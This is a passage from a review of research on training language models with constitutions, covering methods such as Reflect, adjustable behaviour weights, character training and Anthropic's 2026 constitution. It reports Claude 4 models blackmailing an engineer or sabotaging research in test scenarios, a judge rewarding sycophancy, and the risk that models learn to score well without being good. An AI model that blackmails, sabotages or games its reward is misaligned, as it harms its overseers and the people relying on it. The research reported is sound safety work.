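Violations fell in every case, but the percentages are per principle, so they understate how often a user would see a violation. If violations were independent, a 3.5% rate on each of 12 principles would mean that about a third of answers still broke at least one.

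Reflect also costs more to run than the constitution alone, using 5.0 times as many tokens with GPT-4.1-mini on the single questions. Bell and colleagues compare it with an adaptation of Self-Refine, an older self-correction method, which used 9.8 times as many tokens for one round and 28 times as many for the full procedure. They call the violation rates comparable, but Reflect's 3.5% is nearly twice the 1.8% that Self-Refine reached after one round. On an easier constitution about being helpful, honest and harmless, violations fell from 0.27% to 0.20% with Reflect but rose to 0.60% after one round of Self-Refine, so skipping unnecessary revisions can reduce violations as well as save money.

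A constitution in the prompt can only partly override a model's earlier training. When Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness", the answers became more combative, but the model didn't comply with the truly harmful requests and refused 12% of the prompts. This is good for safety, but it also suggests that a community whose values conflict with a model's training may not get what it asks for.

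Reflect's answers can also serve as training data. Supervised fine-tuning on them raised GPT-4.1-mini's average rating by almost three points, while DPO raised it by only 0.02. The DPO result is probably weak evidence about DPO in general. The model had written even the rejected answers with the constitution in its prompt, so each pair contrasted two answers that mostly followed it. The DPO run also used a learning-rate multiplier one-twentieth of that used for supervised fine-tuning.

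### Turning a constitution into adjustable scores

Gaebler and colleagues, mostly at New York University and Harvard, wanted to let developers change one behaviour without affecting the others. They had Claude Opus 4.7 break Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust.

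The model being trained scores several candidate answers on each behaviour. It also ranks the same answers under the constitution's guidance. The researchers then fit a weight for each behaviour so that the weighted total predicts the rankings:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is an answer's score for behaviour $k$ and $w_k$ is that behaviour's weight. A developer can read the weights, change some of them and recalculate the totals. The model then trains by supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answer for each prompt.

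Suppose a user says they love their own poem and asks for feedback. Answer A scores 4 for fulfilling the request and 4 for sycophancy, while answer B scores 3 and 1. With weights of 0.5 for fulfilling the request and 0.1 for sycophancy, A gets 2.4 and B gets 1.6, so the model learns from A, the more flattering answer. If the developer changes the sycophancy weight to −0.3, A drops to 0.8 and B to 1.2, and the model learns from B.

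Something like this happened with Gemma 3 12B, whose rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight even though Claude's constitution explicitly discourages it. In an ordinary preference model, nobody would have seen this without testing for it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B, so the three judges differed even in the direction of the weight, despite using the same constitution. Penalising sycophancy made all three models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This also worked on arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions.

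Other weights worked as intended, with some side effects. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones made answers more conservative, including on topics left out of training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, and made some more liberal. A developer can use the weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and harm, but can't remove the trade-off.

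The list of behaviours can also keep some biases out of trained models. Gaebler and colleagues flipped preference labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary preference models passed this bias on to the models they trained, while the weighted scores passed on very little. The list has an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so the weights can't directly favour stereotypes.

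All of these experiments involved choosing from fixed sets of answers. Reinforcement learning would optimize the scores more strongly, and a model might learn to produce answers that score well without being good. It could also drift on any behaviour the list leaves out.

### Training a character into open models

Maiya and colleagues wanted to fill a different gap in research. AI companies train their assistants to have a particular character, but the researchers describe this practice as "effectively unstudied in the academic literature". They gave three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters 11 different personas, including humorous, loving, sarcastic and deliberately malicious ones.

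"Open Character Training" presents its method as a variation on Constitutional AI, but the method keeps little of the original besides the constitution. Each constitution is a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in the persona with the constitution in its prompt. The smaller model being trained answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. No model critiques or revises an answer, and no judge compares the two answers to each prompt.

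In the next stage, which the researchers call introspection, the small model writes about itself. It answers ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each, for example by writing a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is supposed to teach the model details of the character that aren't in the constitution.

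To test how firmly a persona had taken hold, the researchers started conversations with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue. They then used a classifier to identify the persona. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was higher after introspection than after DPO alone, rising from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. Introspection itself may not be the cause, because this stage also gave the models more training and practice at long conversations. Maiya and colleagues say the cause needs further study.

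They also report that only the malicious persona noticeably reduced the models' general abilities, but their figures show that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. GLM 4.5 Air served as the teacher and then judged several of the tests, and the researchers acknowledge that using models this way may introduce bias and circularity.

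### Anthropic changed its approach as well

While universities were adapting the 2022 method, Anthropic, which had invented it, moved away from it. In January 2026, the company replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains the reasons for them. It had come to believe that a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way to use good judgement in new situations. It kept firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases, such as helping with bioweapons.

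The new constitution is also far longer, at over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), compared with about a page for each stage in 2022. Claude still uses the constitution to rank possible answers for training, which was part of the older method, but it now also writes answers that fit the constitution and material that teaches later models what the constitution contains.

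In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested some of these methods at Anthropic. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios that tempted them to. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

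A much smaller dataset without such scenarios did at least as well. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. The rate of bad behaviour was about 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it. The rewriting is recognisably the revision step from 2022, with a much better model and a more carefully chosen passage.

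Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. This was a fairly easy test of whether they would last, because the reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI and found less durable effects. The effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and neither kind of document made much difference on more realistic tests.

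In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who had found that some training carried over well and some didn't. Even the company with the most experience of constitutions therefore can't assume that a model will apply one in every context.

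### What this means for studies that repeat the 2022 recipe

Such studies can still show which parts of the method work on small models, but they provide little evidence about how companies align models now, because they mostly train and test on harmful questions in a chat. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's chat-based safety training had been enough for chat but not for models that use tools and act on their own. A reproduction that halves the attack success rate in chat may therefore leave the model's behaviour as an agent unchanged, and researchers would only discover this by testing it with tools in situations where it could be tempted to misbehave.

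The recipe's first stage still looks worthwhile despite its age, given how much the rewriting mattered in 2026. University researchers could use a recent open model to rewrite advice about dilemmas instead of responses to requests for help with crimes.

Academic research could also test the central claim behind the new constitution by comparing a constitution that gives reasons with one that states the same principles without them. Kutasov and colleagues showed that explanations in the training answers help, but they didn't make this comparison. Del Pinal and colleagues' results give some cause for doubt, because one-line instructions reduced harmful answers on Qwen3.5 about as well as ten articles did. Two versions of one constitution, a small open model and several random seeds would be enough for a first answer.

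### Whether academic results reached the labs

There is little documented evidence that academic aims came to differ from the original ones. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, doesn't mention any academic reproduction of CAI in its main text. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic co-wrote both that study and *Open Character Training*, which came out six months earlier and also trains models on text about their own character. Either project could easily have influenced the other through him, but a shared author doesn't prove that it did.

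The clearest case of influence is DPO, a method from Stanford that Meta used to train Llama 3. Maiya and colleagues then borrowed Meta's adjustment to the DPO loss for their own academic work. In its study of documents, OpenAI also tested outside work, using documents from research by Tice and colleagues. That research concerns what a model reads before it becomes an assistant, though, and isn't a version of CAI.

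Companies also use public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had Claude agents search the literature, propose training methods and improve scores on tests such as HarmBench, which many academic CAI studies use. Academic methods could reach a lab through such a search without anyone deciding to adopt them. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and were also effective on models up to 4.7 times larger.

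These agents can already do research that tests small variations on CAI against a public benchmark. Research on supervising more capable models is harder to automate because it has no such objective score. This gives universities a new reason to return to that aim, which they mostly left behind.
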